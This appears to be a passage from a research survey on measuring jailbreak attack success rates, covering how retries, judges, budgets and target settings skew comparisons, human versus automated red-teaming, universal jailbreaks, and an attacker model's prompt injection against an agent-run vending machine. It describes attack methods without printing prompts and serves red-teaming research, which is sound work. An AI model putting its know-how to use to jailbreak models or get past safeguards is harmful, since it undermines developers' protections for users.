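Researchers could build such a test using harmless material. The target would protect made-up information, but the researchers would train it to reveal that information under an unusual condition invented for the test. Its replies would contain hints from which an attentive attacker could infer the condition. A second target would protect the same information but have a well-known weakness. In a third version, the researchers would tell the attacker about the invented weakness to check that it could exploit it.

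Suppose one attacker succeeds on 80% of attempts against the familiar weakness, 30% against the new one, and 75% against the new one when told about it. This attacker can evidently exploit the new weakness but often fails to find it, so its success against ordinary targets probably depends heavily on recall. An attacker that scored 80%, 70% and 75% would be working out the weakness from the target's replies. Both attackers would score 80% if they were tested only against ordinary targets.

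An artificial condition may be more like a puzzle than like persuasion, so a good result would not prove that an attacker reasons the same way against a real target. A simpler check, using real targets, would have the attacker write all its messages before the conversation starts, then compare the result with an ordinary conversation of the same length. If the prepared script does as well, the attacker gained nothing from reading the replies. If the script does much worse, the attacker was adapting to the target, although each adaptation could still draw on something the attacker remembered.

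Whether an attacker recalls known jailbreaks or devises new ones matters most for predicting its future scores. A recalled jailbreak that works is just as harmful as a new one, but developers can train their models against published methods. As they do, an attacker that depends on recall should score lower, while one that can devise a new approach for each target should keep more of its score.

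## How much of the score comes from the target, the judge and the number of tries?

The target, the judge and the number of tries can change a score enough to reverse the order of two attackers. In one experiment, a published attack method led another by 18 percentage points against GPT-4o, but trailed it by 23 points once both had the same budget and success required agreement from the same three judges. A difference between two attack success rates (ASRs) is therefore weak evidence that one attacker is better, unless both were tested under the same conditions.

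### The number of tries

If an attempt works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent and equally likely to work, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, all k = 10 attempts fail about 35% of the time. An attacker that would score about 10% with one attempt per request would therefore score about 65% with ten.

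Real attempts don't fit the formula this neatly, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts work 20% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 10%, but ten attempts now succeed on only 45% of the requests, and more attempts can never raise the score above 50%. The data in *MultiBreak* show a similar shortfall. Against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 26.6% of the pre-written conversations worked on a single try, according to a GPT judge. The formula predicts that about 95% would work at least once in ten tries, but only 77.9% did.

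Researchers disagree about how ASR actually changes with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from the finding that the negative logarithm of the average ASR falls as a power of the number of tries, much more slowly than the exponential fall the formula implies for a single request. This can happen when the average includes many requests with very low success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and instead models the single-try rates with a log-normal distribution. Either way, nobody can reliably convert a ten-try ASR into a one-try ASR without results for each request.

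Attempts can also affect one another. A refusal stays in the target's conversation history and may make the next refusal more likely. The attacker may use the refusal to improve its next message, or it may send much the same message again.

Sometimes the attempts barely differ. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), one set of a hundred attempts per request sent the same text each time to a target with its randomness turned off, so the replies differed only because of irregularities in how the server processed them. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the target at least gave a different reply almost every time. With randomness turned on, sending the same message again can produce a very different result. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that text prompts that had already jailbroken a model worked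 again only about 30% of the time.

Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scene. Against the model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the fictional method only one. With five replies each, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The five-reply setup also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

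### Five attack methods under the same rules

The most thorough test of these effects is Zhang and colleagues' *MT-JailBench*, which ran five published multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench goals. Two of them, Crescendo and XTeaming, base each message on the target's last reply. The other three, Chain of Attack (CoA), ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), plan their messages in advance but can revise any that fail.

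Each method first ran with the settings from its original paper, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. It then ran with at most ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The team scored the results both with each method's usual judge and by requiring three judges to agree. The table shows ASRs averaged over four targets (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B).

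| Method | Ample budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Ample budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| FITD | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| XTeaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

The limited budget hurt ActorBreaker most, since that method normally restarts with a new approach when a conversation fails. XTeaming also relies on restarts, and CoA relies on going back to earlier turns. The limit did not lower Crescendo's score on average.

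FITD's average fell the most under the three judges, from 86% to 20%. When the team scored FITD's conversations with CoA's judge alone, the ASR was less than half the ASR with FITD's own judge. A judge designed alongside an attack may end up suited to that attack.

However, requiring three judges to agree does not give the true success rate, because the panel misses any real jailbreak that the strictest judge misses. Crescendo, XTeaming and ActorBreaker had used the strictest judge from the start, which partly explains why their scores fell less than those of CoA and FITD.

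Two comparisons on single targets show how the budget and the judge interact.

| Conditions | CoA, on GPT-4o | Crescendo, on GPT-4o | FITD, on GPT-5 | XTeaming, on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample budget, own judge | 92.5% | 74.2% | 71.1% | 56.6% |
| Limited budget, own judge | 80.5% | 79.3% | 65.4% | 31.8% |
| Ample budget, three judges | 49.1% | 64.8% | 12.0% | 37.7% |
| Limited budget, three judges | 44.7% | 67.3% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

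On GPT-4o, CoA starts 18.3 points ahead of Crescendo. The limited budget alone shrinks the lead to 1.2 points, or two goals out of 159. The three judges alone put Crescendo 15.7 points ahead, and both changes together put it 22.6 points ahead. (Crescendo's rise from 74.2% to 79.3% with a smaller budget is probably chance, since it amounts to eight goals.)

When each method is scored by its own judge, FITD leads XTeaming by 14.5 points on GPT-5. Limiting the budget widens the lead to 33.6 points, because XTeaming depends on restarts and FITD does not. But under the three judges, XTeaming leads whatever the budget. A researcher who matched the budgets but not the judges would therefore have been more confident in the wrong ranking.

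Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between methods to find out which parts mattered. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced the part that writes messages, then the part that revises failed messages, then the part that decides whether to continue, retry or restart, keeping the best version at each step. The message writer mattered most, and those from other methods did much worse than Crescendo's. The other two parts brought moderate gains. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest methods under matched conditions, both adapt each message to the conversation, which the team suggests may explain why they do well. But the message writers also differ in their prompts and examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adapting.

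The number of complete runs also affects how the message writers compare. With the other parts held the same, Crescendo's message writer reached a high ASR within the first few runs, while XTeaming's improved more slowly and had roughly caught up after 15. A test that stopped after three runs would have shown Crescendo's clearly ahead.

### What the judge counts

The same attack can get very different scores from two judges. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its ASR was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the reply was. On one target, 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

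Modern judge models disagree too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of three Anthropic models mentioned earlier, sent 6,840 apparent successes to five judges from different companies. Four of the judges called between 58.3% and 66.5% of the replies harmful, while the fifth called only 20.0% harmful. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least four judges called it harmful. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the apparent successes for one combination of method and target but only 15.5% for another, so the original scores would have exaggerated some results far more than others.

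Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this distortion when each goal gets one reply:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge labels as jailbreaks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as jailbreaks. In the paper's example, two targets have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first target, and 90% and 30% for the second. The error rates can also differ between attack methods, so using one judge for every attacker does not guarantee a fair comparison.

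False positives inflate the score more as the number of tries grows. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks and its errors are independent, an attacker that never succeeds will still score about 18% with ten replies per goal and 64% with fifty. A tester who measures the judge's accuracy on single replies should therefore also check how often it is wrong about whole conversations.

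A judge that works well on one target may do badly on another. *MultiBreak* compared two judges' verdicts with human ratings. On replies from the small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard agreed with people 77% of the time and a GPT judge 13%. On replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama Guard agreed with people 78% of the time and the GPT judge 89%.

The tester must also decide which replies the judge will score. Some tests score only the last reply, which penalises an attacker that keeps talking after it has succeeded. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) measures this penalty by scoring every turn of the same conversations. Among conversations with a jailbreak on some turn, the last reply was not judged a jailbreak in up to 37.5% of cases for the FITD method, but in at most 8.4% for TRACE. Scoring every turn avoids this penalty but gives the judge more chances to make a false positive.

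### Conversation or repeated tries?

A multi-turn attacker might succeed because it builds on earlier replies, or only because each turn gives it another try. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single messages. By the formula above, at least one of five independent messages with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time. Five real retries would probably do worse than that, because some requests are harder than others, but still much better than 35%. Extra tries could therefore explain much of the gap, so a fair test compares a five-turn conversation with five separate messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) follows this principle by giving the single-turn method PAIR five queries and multi-turn methods up to five turns.

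The timing of successes suggests that many attackers hardly use the conversation. In *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), successful attacks took 1.20 to 1.37 turns on average, depending on the target, and the median was one. That attacker's training rewarded early success, so other attackers may take longer. In the 15 conversations run by Owiredu-Ashley, three of the four jailbreaks came on the first turn. The fourth came after a flat refusal, when the attacker presented the request differently and the target complied. The refusal may have helped shape the second message, but that message might also have worked in a new conversation.

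In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested how much of a successful conversation the attack still needs when it is repeated. They removed the attacker's messages from the beginning, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that works about as well as the full sequence did. Dividing it by the original number of messages gives a ratio, which is 1 if the attack needed all of them.

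For successful two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with XTeaming and 0.68 with TROJail, a trained attacker. The ratio for a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean that more than half of the attacks worked with the last message alone. For longer attacks, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. It was 0.51 in the largest set of five-turn attacks, which had 111 successes.

These results fall between the two explanations. A ratio of 0.51 means a five-turn attack typically still needed its last two or three messages, so it had not become a single-turn jailbreak. As Wei and colleagues point out, the attacker may also have needed the removed turns to work out what to say later. If the target's replies are random, trying several lengths and keeping the shortest that works will also make the horizon look somewhat shorter than it is.

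*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) gives direct evidence that dialogue history matters. The researchers removed the history from an attack on Llama 3 8B, leaving repeated single messages. They concluded that isolated prompts cannot explain the failures and that the accumulated history helps cause them. Refusals left in the history can also hurt the attacker. When the researchers turned off a retry mechanism that kept refusals out, the attack's success rate fell by 19.7%. This fits the earlier finding from R³ that deleting refusals helped the attacker.

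*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation by examining the target's internal activity during Crescendo attacks. By the end of the conversation, the target's activity during harmful replies resembled its activity for harmless text more than for harmful text. The pattern was clearly different when the target received only the last message. Earlier turns may therefore keep the target from treating the final request as harmful.

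*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that adaptive conversations beat adaptive single messages for some tasks and targets but not others, although later turns always exposed some new failures. In *APort Vault* (2026), a study of AI agents that authorise payments, almost all the benefit of using multiple turns came from one kind of attack. Its successes rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn ones, while successes for the other six kinds combined rose only from 9 to 18. That study counted payments, not harmful replies, but an average gain in a jailbreaking test could also come mostly from one kind of attack.

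Conversation history probably does help some attacks, but many published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn ASRs exaggerate its value because the multi-turn attacker had more tries. A better test would give one attacker ten messages to send either in one conversation or in ten new ones, with full memory of the replies in both cases. Kour and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with five messages, and the single conversation worked better on only two of four targets. Someone should repeat the experiment with current models.

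### The target and its settings

Changing the target can reverse the ranking of two attack methods even when the budget and judge stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested Crescendo, XTeaming and CrescendoX, which combines parts of the other two, on 21 targets. Against Ministral 3 8B, XTeaming reached 96% of its goals and Crescendo 87%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, Crescendo reached 21% and XTeaming less than 1%. CrescendoX beat both on 19 targets but lost to Crescendo on the two Claude models.

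Testing attackers on a target that they can all jailbreak reveals little about them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same argument about testing targets. If an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failure is nine times as likely against a safe model. If it works 90% of the time on both, a failure gives no information about whether the model is safe, despite the attack's high success rate. The most useful targets for testing attackers are those that strong attackers can jailbreak and weak ones usually can't.

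The score depends on the target's settings as well as on which model it is. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells products for securing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the results.

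| Target | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points, or about half. An attacker tested against Grok with reasoning off could therefore appear twice as good as an equally able one tested with reasoning on. The result covers only one model, and reasoning may affect others differently.

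The gaps between the two columns don't isolate the effect of having a conversation, because the single-turn tests used prompt templates while the multi-turn tests used conversational strategies. This difference in methods may help explain why the Amazon Nova models did better in the multi-turn tests. The report also counts about 4.8 attacks per conversation and treats them as independent, which probably makes its margins of error too narrow. It tested models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might have.

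The number of tries can also determine whether a setting affects the score. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models while varying temperature, which controls how random the replies are. With one reply per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but with 49 it rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others, and 49 tries were enough for many of those to succeed at least once.

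### When two ASRs are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the ASRs estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to estimate.

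To apply the first condition, a tester has to specify the goals, the criterion for success, what the attacker was allowed to do, and how individual attempts combine into a result for each goal. A comparison of attackers should also specify the target and its settings.

A comparison discussed by Chouldechova and colleagues fails the first condition. A 2023 paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method could draw 392 replies for each request and submit the most promising one, while the older method got a single final reply. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but those two figures can't show that it is.

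Poorly chosen goals can fail the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests, ten of which were about political activities. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of those ten, so getting an answer to any of the other nine is not necessarily a jailbreak.

For unaided attackers, the simplest way to meet both conditions is to run all of them in one experiment, with the same goals, targets, budget and judge. Comparing scores from separate experiments is possible but needs much more information. A report should state at least:

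- the attacker's exact version, instructions and reasoning setting, any help it received, and how often it refused to attack
- the target's exact version, system prompt, reasoning setting, temperature and filters, and whether it remembered the whole conversation
- where the harmful goals came from, how many there were, and how often the target complied when asked directly
- the limits on turns, retries, restarts and target queries, and whether the attack stopped at the first success
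- the judge's instructions and threshold, which replies it read, and its error rates against human ratings for each attacker and target
- what the percentage counts, since 97.14% of requests succeeding in at least one of 36 attacker-target pairs is very different from 97.14% of conversations succeeding
- the margin of error, and whether it allows for repeated attempts at the same goal
- the judge's verdict on every turn, so that others can recalculate the ASR for a smaller budget or a different scoring rule

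Testers can publish the verdicts without making the attacks public. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but released the judges' scores and reasoning.

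## How do unaided tests compare with real adversaries?

A test of an unaided attacker most resembles an attack by a novice who asks one chatbot to jailbreak another and gives it no further help. Experts achieve far more, and so do groups that can train their own attackers. An unaided score is a lower bound on what a real adversary could achieve only if the adversary faces the same target with the same safeguards and can find a model that will carry out the attack.

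### The range of adversaries

Adversaries differ in skill, time, money, access to the target and the help they can get. The table gives four examples and the kind of test closest to each.

| Adversary | Skill and time | Money and access | Help | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chatbot | No experience; minutes | An ordinary account | Whatever a second chatbot offers | Direct requests, or an unaided attacker |
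| Persistent amateur | Some practice; days | A few hundred dollars and several accounts | Published techniques, free attack software | Automated search through known techniques |
| Expert red-teamer | Long practice; hours or days | A professional testing budget | Own experience, colleagues | Timed attacks by people |
| Group that trains its own attacker | Research staff; months | Large computing budget, perhaps a private copy of the target | Practice and feedback from a great many attempts | A trained attacker model |

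These categories overlap because one person's skill can help another. For example, a novice can copy an expert's working jailbreak without having the expert's experience.

### Novices and persistent amateurs

Direct evidence on novices is scarce. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute timed its own experts and expected novices to take far longer, but gave no figure. It also found that models answered some malicious requests directly, so a novice may not need a jailbreak.

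The evidence on persistent amateurs is better. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team tested both sets on requests about cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains.

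| Target, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's advantage is larger than it appears from the counts, because the expert's set was half the size of the random set. An expert-chosen attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

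Yet both methods found much the same weak points. Across the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert-chosen attacks correlated at 0.93. A low-effort random search can therefore show where a poorly defended target is weak, even if it greatly understates how easily an expert could exploit it.

An amateur starting from nothing would pay more than $58. FAR.AI explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Professionals built that toolkit and adapted most of the public techniques, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. The attacks were also fixed messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, so they don't show what an amateur could achieve by reading the replies and adjusting.

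### Expert red-teamers

The best-known measurement of human experts comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red-teamers, most of whom had already tested at least three frontier models before release, attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different experimental defence. They worked through an ordinary chat window on 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had at most 30 minutes per request. Up to three people could try the same request, each starting afresh.

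| Defence | Human experts | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which covered fewer attacks.)

The study's main finding is that human attackers had a success rate above 70% against defences that had held automated attacks to single digits. This is a good description of the results for LAT and CYGNET. Against RR, people succeeded on only about half of the requests, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Scale AI later released 537 of the successful conversations, after removing sensitive material.

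The experts had other advantages besides skill. All six automated attacks sent a single message, while the experts could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. They could also adjust the randomness of the target's replies. The study therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of conversation, and Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated results.

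The zero-shot method of Perez and colleagues was the closest of the study's six automated attacks to an unaided attacker. In a separate experiment on a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of dangerous biology, this method recovered the answer to one of 43 questions, while people recovered 22.

But those people spent 240 hours on the task, or about 11 hours per success, even though the average successful attempt took only 20 minutes. An average over successful attempts leaves out the time people spent failing, so it can make a target look much easier to jailbreak than it was.

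The AI Security Institute's figures avoid this problem because they record how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, adds more comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, different kinds of harm | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
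| Recent systems from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The experts used a publicly known attack in the 10-minute case in the first row, while the seven-hour case required a new one. Davies calls time a rough measure, and the time needed depends on who is attacking. Still, the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so recording only whether one existed would not have shown which systems were better defended.

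The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, targets' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. This gives reason to doubt the earlier forecast that human red-teamers will succeed less often simply because targets become more capable.

The time spent finding a universal jailbreak is also divided among all the requests it unlocks. Seven hours is long for one answer, but over 100 requests it comes to about four minutes each. Anyone who receives a copy can use it with almost no further work until the developer blocks it.

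A model that resists 1,500 ready-made attacks may not resist an expert for a day. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in either set of attacks, but the AI Security Institute found one for cyber requests after six hours of expert work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so the two teams may not have faced the same defences.

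### Groups that train their own attacker

OpenAI's GPT-Red shows what an attacker can do after extensive training. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, using as much computation as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public competition and succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

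That result concerns prompt injection, not conversational jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the target is usually working for someone else, and the attacker succeeds by getting it to take an action, such as sending private data. A conversational jailbreaker has to persuade the target to provide harmful content. A model could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often GPT-Red would succeed in a jailbreaking test.

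GPT-Red also benefited from practising in a simulation. Before attacking a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, it received a description of the system and a simulation in which it could watch the agent's actions. After refining its attacks there, it achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order. An unaided attacker can't practise this way and has to learn about the target during the actual attack.

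A trained attacker's advantage can disappear once a developer trains against it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An outside group would not normally share its attacks with the developer, so its advantage might last longer. It also would not need OpenAI's budget to benefit from training an attacker, given how much Hu and colleagues improved a 27-billion-parameter open model.

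### Recent targets under automated attack

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests a fairly modest adversary against three Anthropic models, which were among the best-defended targets of 2026. The attackers were open models of about 30 billion parameters with their refusals removed, running on local hardware and using attack methods from free software. Someone with technical ability but little knowledge of jailbreaking could assemble a similar setup.

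The table shows the percentage of attempts that at least four of five judges confirmed as jailbreaks.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, guided by scores | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive message, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises for the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Opus 4.8 produced harmful output for an automated attacker on about one request in twelve, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it. The attacker's success rate matters to an adversary who wants one particular answer, while someone who needs reliable help with a long project cares more about whether a universal jailbreak exists.

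Fable 5.1 was 18 times as likely as the older Fable 5 to be jailbroken by a single persuasive message. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. But a stronger attacker should have raised jailbreak rates everywhere, and the rate for requests involving child safety fell by almost half under repeated rewriting, so robustness apparently improved there even though it worsened against single persuasive messages.

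Fable 5 did well partly because it often returned no text. This happened in 44% of attempts with the first two methods, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, repeated rewriting succeeded roughly 10% of the time against each model. A blank reply keeps harmful content from an attacker as well as any other defence does. But if a later version of Fable 5 returned fewer blanks, attacks could succeed more often even if its replies were just as careful.

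### When is an unaided score a lower bound?

Suppose an unaided attacker succeeds on a share U of the harmful requests, and an adversary with the same attacker and some extra help succeeds on a share A. The adversary can ignore the help and do what the tester did, so U should be a lower bound on A.

An unaided attacker's true success rate is a lower bound for an adversary with help if the target, its safeguards, the attack budget and the standard for success all stay the same. The adversary must also be able to tell when to ignore the help, because bad advice can lower an attacker's success rate, and an adversary who always followed it might do worse than the unaided attacker. The measured rate may be higher than the true one. If an attacker succeeds on 12 of 50 requests, the measured rate is 24%, but a cautious lower bound is 14%, the bottom of the confidence interval.

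The bound is useful under these conditions. Someone who can query the model through an API, with no extra filters, faces much the same target as the tester. If an unaided attacker gets seriously harmful replies from that model, the problem exists even if the skill of real adversaries is uncertain.

The bound can fail when the adversary uses a finished product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company combines the model's own refusals with filters and later detection of misuse. Suppose an unaided attacker scores 30% against a bare model, 80% of the jailbreaks the judge recorded are real, and the product's filters let through a quarter of the real ones. The attacker would then succeed on 6% of requests in the product, so the 30% score would overstate its success there fivefold.

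A test may allow more attempts than a real attacker could make before being banned. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, an attacker allowed 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once 92% of the time. If each failure also carries a 5% chance of a ban, the figure falls to 51%. The attacker could open another account, but that takes time and perhaps money, and the company may recognise the pattern.

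Companies can also make a target model stricter for particular users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who hasn't been flagged may therefore face a more permissive target than a persistent attacker would.

The target of an attack can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, then restored it on June 30 with a new system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts. Franco had published the first results on Fable 5 by mid-June, so they probably describe the model without the new system. They may not be a lower bound on what attackers can achieve against Fable 5 since its return.

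A lenient judge can invalidate the bound even if the target doesn't change. Franco kept every judge's verdict, so we can see how the results change with the number of judges who must agree. These figures combine repeated rewriting with the single persuasive message.

| Judges required, out of five | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
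| Four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high under the most lenient rule as under the strictest. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported that the strongest method succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the revision. One of the original judges confirmed almost everything, so one more confirming vote was usually enough for a majority.

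Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. Franco's panel saw only the replies that an initial scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover any jailbreaks the scorer missed. In a human-labelled sample, Timm and colleagues' automated judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. A score from judges like these is a safer lower bound, because most of their mistakes lower the attacker's score.

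A real adversary also needs an attacker model that will cooperate. A tester may have removed the model's refusals or found a prompt that gets around them. An ordinary user who asks the same model to attack another may be refused, in which case the tester's score is not a lower bound on what that user can achieve. The score still applies to someone who can run an openly released model without refusals, as Franco did, and the number of such people is probably growing as hardware gets cheaper.

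Finally, a person refused by a robust model can try a weaker one. In FAR.AI's tests, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. A low success rate against Claude Fable 5 is therefore a poor measure of the danger from a person willing to use Grok 4.5 instead, provided Grok is capable enough for the task.

### Does a jailbreak yield useful help?

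A target can comply with a harmful request and still give a poor answer. Someone with no expertise may not notice the mistakes, so the value of a jailbreak depends partly on how capable the target remains afterward.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions and compared the target model's accuracy with and without them. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. A model that normally answered 80% of the questions correctly would still get about 74% right after a 7.7% loss. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the jailbreak that best evaded Anthropic's filters.

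Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the most demanding set of questions and 12.0% on a set that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. An adversary may therefore get nearly all the facts a model can provide, but considerably less help with carrying out a project.

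Anthropic's researchers asked each question in ten ways and counted the best result for each jailbreak. This reasonably represents a skilled adversary, but a novice would probably choose a worse phrasing and lose more of the model's performance. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current filters, so the averages describe how much performance would remain after a successful attack, not how often attacks would succeed.

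A bigger difficulty in applying these results to unaided attackers is that the jailbreaks were fixed templates that an adversary could apply to any question. An unaided attacker writes its own messages and may change its request along the way. The paper cites earlier work in which some attacks that had a model rewrite the request reduced the target's accuracy by more than 90%. That work used older targets, but the problem could affect any attacker that drifts towards a milder question to get an answer.

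Testers could use harmless material to check how often apparent jailbreaks produce correct answers. They could train a target to refuse difficult questions on some ordinary subject, then have an unaided attacker try to get the answers. If the target answered 80% of the questions correctly before the training and the attacker extracted correct answers to 20%, a judge that counted every full reply as a success might report a much higher figure than 20%. The difference would show how many of the apparent jailbreaks were useless.

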